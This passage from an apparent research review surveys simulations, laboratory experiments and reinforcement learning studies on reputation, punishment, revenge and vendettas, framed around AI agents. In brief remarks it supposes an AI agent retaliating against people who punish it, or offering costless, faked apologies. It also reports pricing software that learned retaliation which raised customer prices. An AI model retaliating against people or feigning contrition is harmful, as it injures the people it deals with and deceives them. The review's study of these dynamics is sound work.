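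In the two-game simulation, about 2% of agents per generation make a mistake or suffer a false report. Agents in bad standing earn about half as much as the rest and so have half as many children. By a rough calculation, the wrongly condemned would then level off at about 4% of the population. Albert and Rusch likewise found that inherited reputations lowered cooperation only slightly when errors were rare. But the wrongly condemned remain a small share mostly because they have fewer children and their families die out.

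Albert and Rusch doubt that this norm is desirable. They suggest, but did not simulate, a milder rule: a child could earn a good reputation by cooperating a few times with reputable partners, thereby giving up what its parent had gained.

A program's record is excellent evidence about how an exact copy will behave. But if developers have retrained a model to stop it from defecting, partners who hold the old record against it will punish the corrected model for what the earlier version did.

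### Starting each generation with a clean slate

Cooperation can survive without inherited reputations if the population contains no opportunists. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated groups that play public goods games. The groups choose some of their members and turn away candidates with a bad average reputation when they have enough others to choose from. Between rounds, agents gossip in pairs, and the listener moves its opinion of a third agent halfway towards the speaker's. Children inherit a strategy, but all reputations go back to zero.

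Free riders always won without gossip, but contributors could take over with it if groups had some choice of members. Groups of 20 needed only two stages of gossip per generation, while groups of four needed at least five.

In groups of four, contributors survived even when listeners mistook nearly half of the good reports for bad ones, because the groups went on excluding free riders. Mistaking bad reports for good ones did more harm, since it let free riders in. These results measure the share of contributors in the population, not what a contributor loses when a group wrongly excludes it. The model also has only two strategies, always contributing and never contributing. It leaves out agents that contribute until a golden opportunity comes along, the type that undid cooperation in Albert and Rusch's simulations.

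*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) presents a mathematical model, rather than a simulation, in which an agent's record lasts for one lifetime. Each agent plays twice, once when young against an old partner and once when old against a young one. Everyone starts with a clear record, but a young agent who exploits a cooperator carries a stigma into old age, where its next partner sees it. Some agents are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. The rest are strategic and always defect in old age because they won't play again.

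Suppose 60% of agents are honest and the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. A strategic young agent who exploits an honest old one gains 2 immediately but loses the chance to exploit a young partner later. If only honest young agents cooperate with old agents whose records are clear, that chance is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent does better by cheating now. If all young agents cooperate with them, the chance is worth 3, and the agent does better by waiting. Both patterns are stable. With these numbers, the population moves towards cooperation if agents expect more than about 24% of strategic young agents to cooperate.

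In this model, strategic agents cooperate when young so that they can cheat someone when old. Forgiveness removes that incentive. In the same example, if more than one in nine stigmas is cleared at random, universal cooperation among the young is no longer an equilibrium. If every stigma is cleared, all strategic agents defect when young as well as when old.

Inherited reputations would not deter these old agents from defecting, because they care only about their own payoffs. Albert and Rusch's agents don't care about their children either, but they follow fixed strategies, and the families that defect shrink. An inherited bad reputation can therefore eliminate defectors over several generations without deterring any of them. It would deter an agent that can think ahead only if that agent cared what happened to its successors.

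### Witnesses, gossip and killing

So far, punishment has meant refusing to cooperate. *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies* (Younger, 2005) simulates agents that kill. A hundred agents, half of them female, live on a 20-by-20 grid with five food sources, which together can feed about 100. They belong to two groups, and they share food, steal it, mate and eventually die of old age. Hungry agents are more likely to steal if they score low on altruism and high on aggression. Thefts can turn into fights, and every fight is fatal to one side.

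Each agent keeps a running total for every other agent. It raises the total when the other agent gives it food and lowers the total when the other agent steals food from it, at most 100 units at a time. When one agent kills another, every member of the victim's group on the same square subtracts 4,000 points from the killer's total. In the runs with revenge, even an unaggressive agent tries to kill any agent it meets whose total is negative, and the better fighter survives. If the avenger loses, witnesses from its group lower the total of the agent that was defending itself.

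When two agents meet, they also average their totals for every other agent. Suppose one has lost 100 units of food to a thief the other has never met. After averaging, each has a total of −50 for the thief. The victim's grudge is half as strong, but both agents are now ready to kill the thief, because any negative total is enough.

A newborn inherits its mother's altruism score, which is equally likely to stay the same, rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.1. It joins its parents' group and starts on their square. Its sex, aggression and fighting ability are random, although Younger restricts females to the lowest tenth of the range for fighting ability. Younger does not list grudges or reputations among the inherited traits. But a newborn can pick up half of a parent's grudge as soon as the two average their opinions, so it may later try to avenge a theft or killing that happened before it was born.

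Younger ran each setting 20 times for 40,000 time steps (ten full lifetimes) and counted how many populations survived. All 20 survived without violence. Nine (45%) survived when thefts could lead to killing, and seven (35%) survived when Younger added revenge. That difference of two runs could easily be due to chance. The case against revenge is stronger if we include the scenarios in which Younger made some agents off limits.

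| Off limits | Survival with violence only | Survival with violence and revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45% | 35% |
| Females | 85% | 40% |
| Own group | 65% | 30% |
| Family | 30% | 10% |
| Own group and females | 100% | 60% |
| Family and females | 80% | 35% |
| Family and own group | 55% | 55% |
| Family, own group and females | 90% | 90% |

*Each figure is the share of 20 populations that survived. Where females were off limits, they didn't attack anyone either.*

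Revenge lowered survival in six of the eight scenarios and left it unchanged in the other two. Across all eight, 110 of 160 populations survived without revenge and 71 of 160 survived with it.

To test tolerance, Younger used the scenario in which family members and females were off limits. Agents now took revenge only when their total for someone fell below a set level. Ignoring totals down to −25 doubled survival, from 7 of 20 runs (35%) to 14 (70%). If tolerance had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. But Younger tried ten levels of tolerance, and survival was between 55% and 85% at all of them, with 142 of the 200 populations surviving overall. Tolerance might not have helped, because it also leaves thieves alive to steal again. Beyond the first small step, more tolerance made no clear difference.

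Tolerant populations were not always peaceful. In one run, agents took revenge only on those whose totals had fallen below −3,200. Theft alone would rarely bring a total that low, but a single witnessed killing would. There was only one revenge death in the first 28,000 time steps, so anyone who stopped the simulation then would have thought revenge caused little trouble in this population. Then 22 agents died in revenge attacks within 100 steps. The revenge may have spread because each act of revenge is another killing, which may have witnesses of its own.

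Feuds usually ended before they destroyed the population. Some killings had no witnesses, and agents blamed individuals rather than groups, so an avenger who did not know the killer had nobody to attack. Averaging could also weaken a grudge until it fell within the tolerated range.

Revenge also did some good by removing thieves. Agents with low altruism made more enemies and were more likely to die before they had children, so populations with more violent deaths ended up with a larger share of agents inclined to share food. Younger had thought this might make up for the killing, but it happened too slowly. Revenge may not have been necessary for it either, because fights over food also killed thieves. When nobody was off limits, Younger's measure of social cohesion, roughly food shared minus food stolen and penalties for killing, was 360 without violence, 410 with violence alone and 380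 with revenge added.

Two further changes suggest that outcomes depend heavily on how agents respond to a grudge. When agents also moved away from anyone they saw with a negative total, the proportion of populations that survived rose from 35% to 95%, but agents shared much less food, and the proportion of deaths from hunger rose from 17% to 45%. When witnesses admired killers instead of resenting them, 80% of populations survived. Killing then no longer gave anyone a reason for revenge, and the proportion of deaths from revenge fell from 9% to 3%.

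These survival rates can't be applied directly to larger societies, because a population of about 100 can die out when a few deaths leave too few mates. When Younger supplied enough food for 400 agents, survival rose from 35% to 70%, even though revenge accounted for a larger share of deaths.

### Why a taste for revenge might die out

Younger's agents all take revenge because they are programmed to. If their willingness to take revenge were inherited and could vary, it might disappear. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, explain why with a game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second. If it doesn't, both get 0. If it does, the second player can cooperate, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives the second player 2 and the first −1. A player who has been cheated can then give up some of its own payoff to reduce the cheater's.

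Let *c* be the number of points a victim gives up to take one point from the cheat, and *v* the total number of points that the victim's temperament leads it to give up. The cheat then loses *v*/*c* points. Cheating gains 1 point, so revenge deters a cheat who expects it if *v* is greater than *c*.

When *c* is 0.5, a victim that gives up 0.1 takes only 0.2 from the cheat, who still gains from cheating. A victim that gives up 0.3 loses three times as much and still deters nobody. Among agents that give up less than 0.5, the more vengeful ones do worse whenever someone cheats them, so selection pushes the trait back towards zero. Agents above 0.5 would do well, but a population that starts near zero cannot get there gradually. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem.

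Even if vengeful agents become established, impostors can undermine them. An agent that looks vengeful but never takes revenge gets the same protection without sacrificing anything. Friedman and Singh compare it to the viceroy butterfly, which birds leave alone because it looks like the foul-tasting monarch. As impostors multiply, testing whether a threat is real becomes worthwhile for cheats.

Small groups can solve both problems. Members meet repeatedly, so a cheat already risks losing future cooperation, and a little vengefulness adds to that risk. In Friedman and Singh's game, a player who expects no revenge cooperates only if they value the future more than half as much as the present. If *v* is half of *c*, which is too little to deter anyone in a single meeting, the threshold falls to a third. Mild vengefulness is therefore useful within the group, and members know each other too well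 for bluffing to work.

Outsiders are harder to deal with because they know only the group's reputation. Each member benefits when outsiders fear the group, but would rather leave the revenge to someone else. Friedman and Singh propose that groups withhold status from members who take less revenge than expected, and that low-status members get last choice of things like land and marriage partners. In their equations, members still fall short of the group's norm for revenge, by an amount equal to the group's tolerance for deviation. If the norm is 3 and the tolerance is 1, members settle at 2.

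Status, like the punishment of non-punishers, could sustain a harmful level of revenge as easily as a useful one. Friedman and Singh get a useful level by assuming that norms spread when they benefit the groups that hold them. They do not simulate this process or work out how a population of groups with different norms would evolve.

Vengefulness may also arise anew in each generation. *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (Tembine, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the conflict in Mali that includes traumatised child soldiers who become "revengers" and whose retaliation helps the violence persist across generations.

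### Peace through mutual fear

Friedman and Singh's vengeful agents must be willing to punish cheats in particular. The simulation in *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017) suggests that indiscriminate aggression can be more successful. Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma and can then fight. Pacifists never attack, avengers attack partners who defected, bullies attack partners who cooperated, and harassers attack either kind. Children inherit one of these four strategies, and each simulation starts with only pacifists.

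Agents differ in strength. They tend to cooperate with partners they think are stronger and defect against those they think are weaker. When an agent wins a fight, the loser and eight observers add the winner to a list of agents to fear, and they then overestimate its strength. If two agents fear each other, each thinks it is the weaker one, and both cooperate. The lists are empty at the start of every generation, so a tough parent passes on its aggressive strategy but not the reputation it gained from it.

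This mutual fear led to cooperation most often in small populations. With the strongest level of fear, about 73% of games ended in mutual cooperation in populations of 50, compared with about 20% when fighting earned no reputation. In populations of 100, the figure was about 48%. In populations of 500, where agents rarely knew anything about their partners, it was only 24%, and the stronger agent usually exploited the weaker. Fights stayed rare in both small and large populations.

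Harassers usually became the most common type, though bullies joined or overtook them in some settings, mostly in large populations. Avengers always remained a minority. Cooperators are mostly the weaker agents, so attacking them is an easy way to build a fearsome reputation, and avengers miss this chance. Part of the result follows directly from the assumption that frightened agents cooperate. But the simulation does show that a population can be fairly peaceful because its members fear each other, without anyone punishing defectors in particular.

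Patrzyk and Takáč then let bystanders attack players. "Rangers" attack agents they see defecting, and "thugs" attack agents they see cooperating. If rangers cooperated with everyone, thugs always took over. Rangers did better if they also refused to cooperate with anyone they had seen defect. This is harsher than the Grudger's rule because it includes defections against other agents. In populations of 50 and 100, rangers who followed this rule took over in 65% of 120 runs. In populations of 500, they could not keep track of enough defectors. Thugs won every time, and nearly every game then ended in mutual defection.

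Even in the small populations, identical settings could produce either outcome, depending on chance events early in the run. Whichever alliance became large enough to intimidate everyone else then stayed in power. Rangers and thugs both enforce a rule by attacking in groups, but only the rangers' rule is to cooperate.

### What such simulations can show

Simulations like these are good at isolating the effect of a single rule. Albert and Rusch could change what children inherit while keeping everything else the same, and Younger could switch revenge on or off, which nobody could do with a real society. If the outcome changes consistently over enough runs, the rule caused the change within that model.

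How far the result applies elsewhere depends on the modellers' choices. Albert and Rusch say that their exact results depend heavily on payoffs, error rates and the initial mix of strategies. Patrzyk and Takáč ran each setting of their first model only once. In Younger's model, every fight kills someone, and survival rates might have been very different if agents had merely stolen back their food.

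The agents are also limited to the responses their programmer gave them. In Albert and Rusch's model, a family with a bad reputation can't move away, hide its ancestry or attack the agents who shun it. Younger's agents do fight back, but they don't inherit reputations at birth. No simulation described here combines inherited reputations with retaliation, so none tests whether agents condemned for a parent's conduct would start a feud.

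## Experiments with people: punishment, counter-punishment and vendettas

Unlike simulated agents, people decide for themselves whether to give in to punishment, ignore it or take revenge. For about 25 years, economists and psychologists have paid volunteers to play games in which players do all three. These experiments provide the only large body of data on what happens when the target of a punishment can retaliate. Researchers have also reused the designs to test language models.

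### Punishment without grudges

Most of this work builds on Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000). They had 112 students play the version of the public goods game described earlier, in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round. The students were able to punish one another in ten rounds but not in the other ten. Some stayed in the same group, while the rest joined a new random group every round.

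Punishers bought points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost 1 token, two cost 2, and the price rose to 30 tokens for ten. If each of three full contributors buys two points against a lone free rider, the free rider loses 60% of its 44 tokens and keeps 17.6, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
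|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

*Average contribution, out of 20 tokens.*

The threat of punishment raised contributions before anyone was punished. In sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, even though players chose their contributions before they could punish. Actual punishment also worked. In the stable groups, players who were punished after holding something back contributed more in the next round 89% of the time.

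The effect on earnings was less impressive. In the first round, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Stable groups with punishment were ahead by round four and changing groups by round nine. By round ten, they earned about 20% and 10% more, respectively, than groups without punishment. The extra contributions alone would have raised earnings in that round by about 41% and 30%, so punishment still used up about half of the benefit in stable groups and two thirds in changing ones.

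In another experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter had people play six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions again rose quickly, even when players knew they would never meet the same person twice (Sigmund, 2007). *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* adds that people punish defectors even when others can't immediately observe it. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They asked people who had not played to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 while the others contributed between 14 and 18. The median anger rating was 6 out of 7.

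But their first experiment left almost no room for grudges. Players never learned who had punished them, and the other members' contributions appeared in a shuffled order each round, so nobody could follow one person's record. The results show what punishment does when the target can't identify the punisher, so they are a poor guide to agents that keep logs.

### Punishing the generous

Even in Fehr and Gächter's groups, players sometimes punished people who had contributed more than the others. Some punishers may have made a mistake or wanted to earn more than everyone else. Others may have taken what Fehr and Gächter call "blind revenge", guessing that the biggest contributors had punished them.

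This antisocial punishment is common in some places. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments in 16 participant pools around the world. Some pools punished only low contributors, while others punished high contributors just as much. Average contributions ranged from 29% of players' tokens in the least cooperative pool to 90% in the most cooperative, according to Begley's *Human nature the world over not so fast*.

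*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in cities such as Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly took the chance to invest together. In others, such as Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial proportion of students paid to punish people more generous than themselves, even though they were benefiting from that generosity.

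In some pools, antisocial punishment cancelled the whole gain in cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found more of it in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. With only 16 pools, that correlation can't show whether a weak rule of law leads people to punish the generous or whether both have some other cause. But the study does show that the same punishment rule can produce very different results depending on who is playing, so giving AI agents a way to punish one another doesn't determine whom they will punish.

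### Punishment between two people

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber and colleagues let people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas pay to punish their partners, and found that those who earned the most punished the least. Luck may explain part of that correlation, since someone who happens to meet cooperative partners will earn more and have less reason to punish.

*When Punishment Pays* makes a different objection, that the result follows from studying pairs. Two players can already sustain cooperation through tit for tat, so a player who pays to hurt the other is bound to do worse. Only larger groups need a way to single out free riders.

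In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) matched strong punishers with weak ones to test whether punishment could still work in pairs if one player was too strong to retaliate against. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made them more likely both to defect again and to retaliate. Weak players were more likely to retaliate when their partner was strong.

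In the follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), 120 students could choose how much to cooperate, in case the earlier all-or-nothing choice had hidden an effect. By spending 1 unit, a strong player could take 6 from their partner, while a weak player could take only 1. Punishment from strong players still failed to increase cooperation, yet both weak and strong players cooperated more when their partner was strong. Perhaps the prospect of a heavy fine deterred some people, even though being fined did not make players more cooperative.

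People also punish by withholding cooperation. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched participants with either a generous partner or an extortioner, whose strategy claims more than its share of the gains from cooperation. The extortioner earned more than every person it played. But people refused to cooperate fully with it, giving up some of their own earnings and costing the extortioner even more, so extortion earned less overall than generosity.

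In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied the working memory available to people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that they cooperated most when it was limited. In theory, a milder grudge can deter defection equally well when memory is longer, but people do not necessarily use longer memory that way. The low cooperation of some language models with long histories therefore looks less peculiar to machines, though people and models may have different reasons for it.

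### When the target can punish back

In an experiment published in 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players in a public goods game punish those who had just punished them. Players punished less and contributed less than when they could not punish back. Counter-punishment can therefore weaken cooperation even without a long feud, because people who expect revenge leave free riders alone.

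However, a single extra stage can't produce a long exchange. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues followed each game with five rounds of punishment and told players exactly who had punished whom. They defined a vendetta as at least three punishments in a row, in which A punishes B, B punishes A, and A punishes B again. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each person contributed or kept €1, and pairs played a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone started with €20 and changed partners after each game.

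| | Groups of four | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 96 | 42 |
| Games per participant | 3 | 5 |
| Smallest punishment | €0.10, takes €0.30 | €0.50, takes €1.50 |
| Punished someone at least once | 85% | 30% |
| Vendettas | 71 | 12 |
| Vendettas per game | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Vendettas per game for each pair of players | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Fehl and colleagues conclude that vendettas flourish in groups and are rare in pairs. The difference looks much smaller in the last row, which is calculated from their figures, because a group of four contains six pairs of players, any of which can start a vendetta. The smallest punishment also cost five times as much in the two-player game, which may have put people off. The experiment does show that a person in a group has more potential enemies, and that a typical group had about one vendetta per game.

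Punishments were less likely to start a vendetta when the target had done something to deserve them. When a contributor punished a free rider in the first round, a vendetta followed 23% of the time. Other first-round punishments, such as one contributor punishing another, led to a vendetta about half the time. But deserved punishments were much more common, so they started roughly two in five of the vendettas that began in that round.

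The vendettas lasted an average of 3.9 of the five rounds, and 46% stopped only because there were no rounds left. Heavier punishments led to heavier counter-punishments. In each of the later games, about ten of the 96 players saved a large punishment for the last round, when the target could no longer retaliate, and spent around €0.90 each on it. Much of this was revenge for punishments received several rounds before. These players held grudges by the definition used here, but waiting kept their grudges from turning into vendettas.

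Contributions in the groups rose from 48% in the first game to 72% in the third. Fehl and colleagues attribute the rise to the early punishment of free riders, which is plausible because contributions usually fall when players can't punish. But the experiment had no comparison group without punishment, so it can't show how much of the rise punishment caused.

The players did not benefit either, finishing with an average of €13.41. They would have kept their €20 if they had all contributed nothing and punished nobody, and full cooperation without punishment would have given them €21.80. Players who took part in vendettas averaged €10.44, and those who stayed out averaged €17.05. The design made large losses likely, because contributing a euro cost a player only €0.60 after the return on it, while one player could fine another as much as €3.

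Other rules produce fewer feuds. Fehl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann in which players could spend all their remaining money on a single punishment. The exchange continued as long as people kept punishing, but only about 7% of groups reached enough rounds for a vendetta to be possible. Most players avoided feuds by not punishing at all, perhaps because revenge could be so severe.

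Outside the laboratory, courts and police may do more to prevent vendettas than fear of revenge does. The Max Planck Society's *An eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth* (2012) notes that blood feuds nearly disappeared in communist Albania and returned after 1990, when state institutions were weak. It also suggests that people who can easily find new partners have less need to fight the old ones. Fehl and colleagues did not test either of these ideas.

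### Why the experiments disagree

The main reply to the pessimistic results is that most experiments are too short. In *The long-run benefits of punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton argued that punishment raises groups' earnings if they play for long enough. Punishment costs the most at the start, while people are learning that the threat is real, and the benefits of cooperation continue afterwards. Earnings in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups followed this pattern within ten rounds.

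In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including its length, the group size, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people, and matched each game with punishment to one without it. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group would get if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would get if everybody did, with no punishment in either case.

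Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. When the comparison was repeated in 20 new settings, with 8 to 12 trials of each, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. Punishment cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in one new setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

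Communication was the best predictor of whether punishment would help, more than three times as important as the next-best predictor. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. Players may have used the chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserved punishment, but the experiment did not test this. The ratio between what a punishment cost the punisher and what it took from the target hardly mattered.

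The finding about game length does not fully explain the earlier results, because Fehr and Gächter's groups improved over time without talking. The results probably also depend on how much people cooperate without punishment. Fehr and Gächter's stable groups contributed only 37% of their tokens when they couldn't punish, so punishment could raise contributions a lot. The groups in the 2025 experiment already contributed 73%. With Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, raising contributions from 73% to 80% would earn a group of four about 3.4 extra tokens a round. If one player then spends 1 token to take 3 from another, the group loses 4, which is more than it gained.

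Counter-punishment experiments suggest that it should also matter whether players know who punished them. Alsobay and colleagues varied this, and it was not among the six features they list as most predictive. But their players had no separate stage for revenge. They had to wait until the next round's punishment stage to retaliate, and by then they might have had more reason to spend their money punishing a free rider.

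These features combine in ways that are hard to predict from general principles. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 lay people to predict the results in the new settings. The academics did no better than the lay people, and none of the 553 beat a fairly simple statistical model. All the participants came from two online platforms, so the model may not work for people like those in the pools that punished generosity.

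### Taking revenge on algorithms

People will also pay to punish a machine. Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, describe experiments comparing human and machine wrongdoers. The more than 6,000 participants retaliated against unfair algorithms as often as against unfair humans, as Dolan (2026) reports in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*. Punishing a machine sometimes, but not consistently, left people less satisfied that justice had been done.

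People are sometimes less angry with machines than with humans. Dolan's *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did, and less still if they found out how the AI had learned its bias from past data. Those people were judging harm done to others, which may explain part of the difference. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) nevertheless see growing evidence that the public is willing to blame AI itself.

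If an AI agent cheats someone, or seems to, that person may well pay to retaliate. A fixed program will behave as before, so the person will have spent the money for nothing. An agent that learns might start treating people more fairly. But if it has learned to retaliate, it might treat the punishment as a new offence and punish the person in return, especially if it never registered its own action as unfair. Among people, vendettas were most likely to start when the target had not clearly earned the punishment.

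The experiments on algorithms provide evidence only for the human half of such a cycle. In some of them, the machine responded to punishment by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers, which strengthened people's sense that justice had been done. That could end a feud early. But a program gives up nothing by making such a promise, and as in the models of guilt and apology, an apology that requires no sacrifice is easy to fake, so people might stop punishing an agent that has not changed.

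Some limits on human feuds may not apply between two programs. Laboratory sessions end, and in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment some players stopped retaliating because they could no longer afford it. Software could retaliate thousands of times with little computing power and keep a perfect record of each exchange, although a developer could add a rule to make it stop. Anger seems to drive much human punishment, so agents without anything like it might never start punishing. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of revenge, and may imitate it whether or not they feel anything.

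People in a laboratory group also differ from one another. Some of Fehl and colleagues' players never retaliated, and their restraint kept some disputes from growing. Agents running on the same model might all retaliate or all refrain, and experiments on mixed groups of people can't show how either kind of group would fare.

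## Reinforcement learning experiments: agents that learn to retaliate

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. When two copies of such a program learn by playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, they tend to end up defecting and do badly. Some researchers have therefore changed the learning rule so that retaliation emerges, and others have built retaliation in. In experiments with pricing software, retaliation appeared without anyone planning it, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

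### Why learners placed together defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. With 3 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

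These probabilities start out random, so on average a partner's moves depend little on what the agent did before. The agent loses a point whenever it cooperates and usually gets nothing back, so its learning rule lowers its chance of cooperating. The same happens to its partner. Once both defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating alone loses another point.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 points a round, barely more than the score for mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues call these agents naive because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, although the other is learning too. A naive learner can discover that its partner retaliates, but its learning rule doesn't account for how its own retaliation could teach the partner to cooperate.

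### LOLA: allowing for the other agent's learning

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) adds that possibility to the learning rule. Call the two agents' strategies θ₁ and θ₂, and the total payoffs they can expect V₁ and V₂. Both totals depend on both strategies. Agent 1 updates its strategy in three steps:

1. It works out which small change in θ₂ would raise V₂ fastest. A naive partner would make this change next.
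2. It looks for the change in θ₁ that would most improve V₁ once the partner has made its own change.
3. It changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In this formula, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change as θ₁ and θ₂ vary, and δ and η set the learning step sizes. A naive learner uses only δ∇₁V₁, the direction that raises its own payoff if the partner stays the same. The added term combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the partner's strategy with how far agent 1 can steer the partner's learning towards that change.

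A simple case shows why this leads to retaliation. Suppose agent 2 ignores the previous round, and agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by *r* after agent 2 cooperates than after it defects. When agent 2 cooperates, it loses 1 point now and gains an average of 2*r* points in the next round. Foerster and colleagues' agents valued the next round at 0.96 of the present one, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if 1.92*r* is greater than 1, or *r* is above about 0.52. The added term increases *r* because agent 1 gains 2 points each time agent 2 cooperates. When *r* reaches 1, agent 1 is playing tit for tat.

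Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points a round, and their play matched tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues paired different kinds of learner in a separate comparison.

| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 |

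*Points per round, with 3 added to the original payoffs. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA.*

A naive learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent takes the larger share. Either agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule the other uses. Using second-order LOLA to try to exploit a LOLA agent left both agents worse off.

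These agents could read each other's exact strategies, which real agents rarely can. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents without this access in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, so the pair gained nothing on average. When LOLA agents had access to each other's networks, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, for a joint gain of 0.6 points per coin. When they had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, for a joint gain of 0.2.

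LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The paper's method makes the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) lists other fixes, including one that combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

### Retaliating just enough

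Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed the retaliation themselves. They wanted an agent that could handle games in which cooperation takes a long series of moves rather than a single action. The agent first trains against a copy of itself in two ways. Rewarding each copy for its own score produces a selfish policy, while rewarding each for the sum of both scores produces a cooperative one.

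The agent follows the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by departing from it. It estimates each gain by simulating many continuations of the game from the partner's actual move and many from the move the cooperative policy would have made, then comparing the partner's average score in the two sets. If the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses somewhat more than it gained. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

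With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 points, and each round of mutual defection earns it 2 fewer than mutual cooperation would. One round of punishment would exactly cancel the gain, so the agent punishes for two rounds. Unlike tit for tat, it then goes back to cooperating whatever the partner did in the meantime. A partner that always defects can therefore exploit it every third round, averaging 2.33 points per round, the same as against generous tit for tat but less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

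Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in the Coin Game, which they call Coins, and compared it with a version of the Grudger.

| Strategy | Score against its own copy | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Measured retaliation | 63 | −16 | 33 |
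| Grudger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The Grudger did no better than an agent that always defects, even though none of its partners defected by accident. It treated every departure from the move it predicted as a defection. Learned policies are only approximate, and two agents can cooperate equally well while making different moves, for example by taking different routes to the same coin. The Grudger soon counted a harmless difference as a defection and never cooperated again. The other retaliator measured what the partner had gained, so it could ignore differences that did no damage. The pattern was the same in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scored gained one point and the opponent lost two.

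A new, selfish agent also learned by playing Coins against each kind of partner. It learned to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected. With the measured retaliator, it learned to cooperate, and both agents scored more. An attempt to repeat this in Pong failed because the learning algorithm was unstable there.

### Extortion that ends in cooperation

LOLA needs a model of how the partner learns, and measured retaliation needs two separately trained policies. In more recent work, agents come to cooperate through extortion, with fairly ordinary training.

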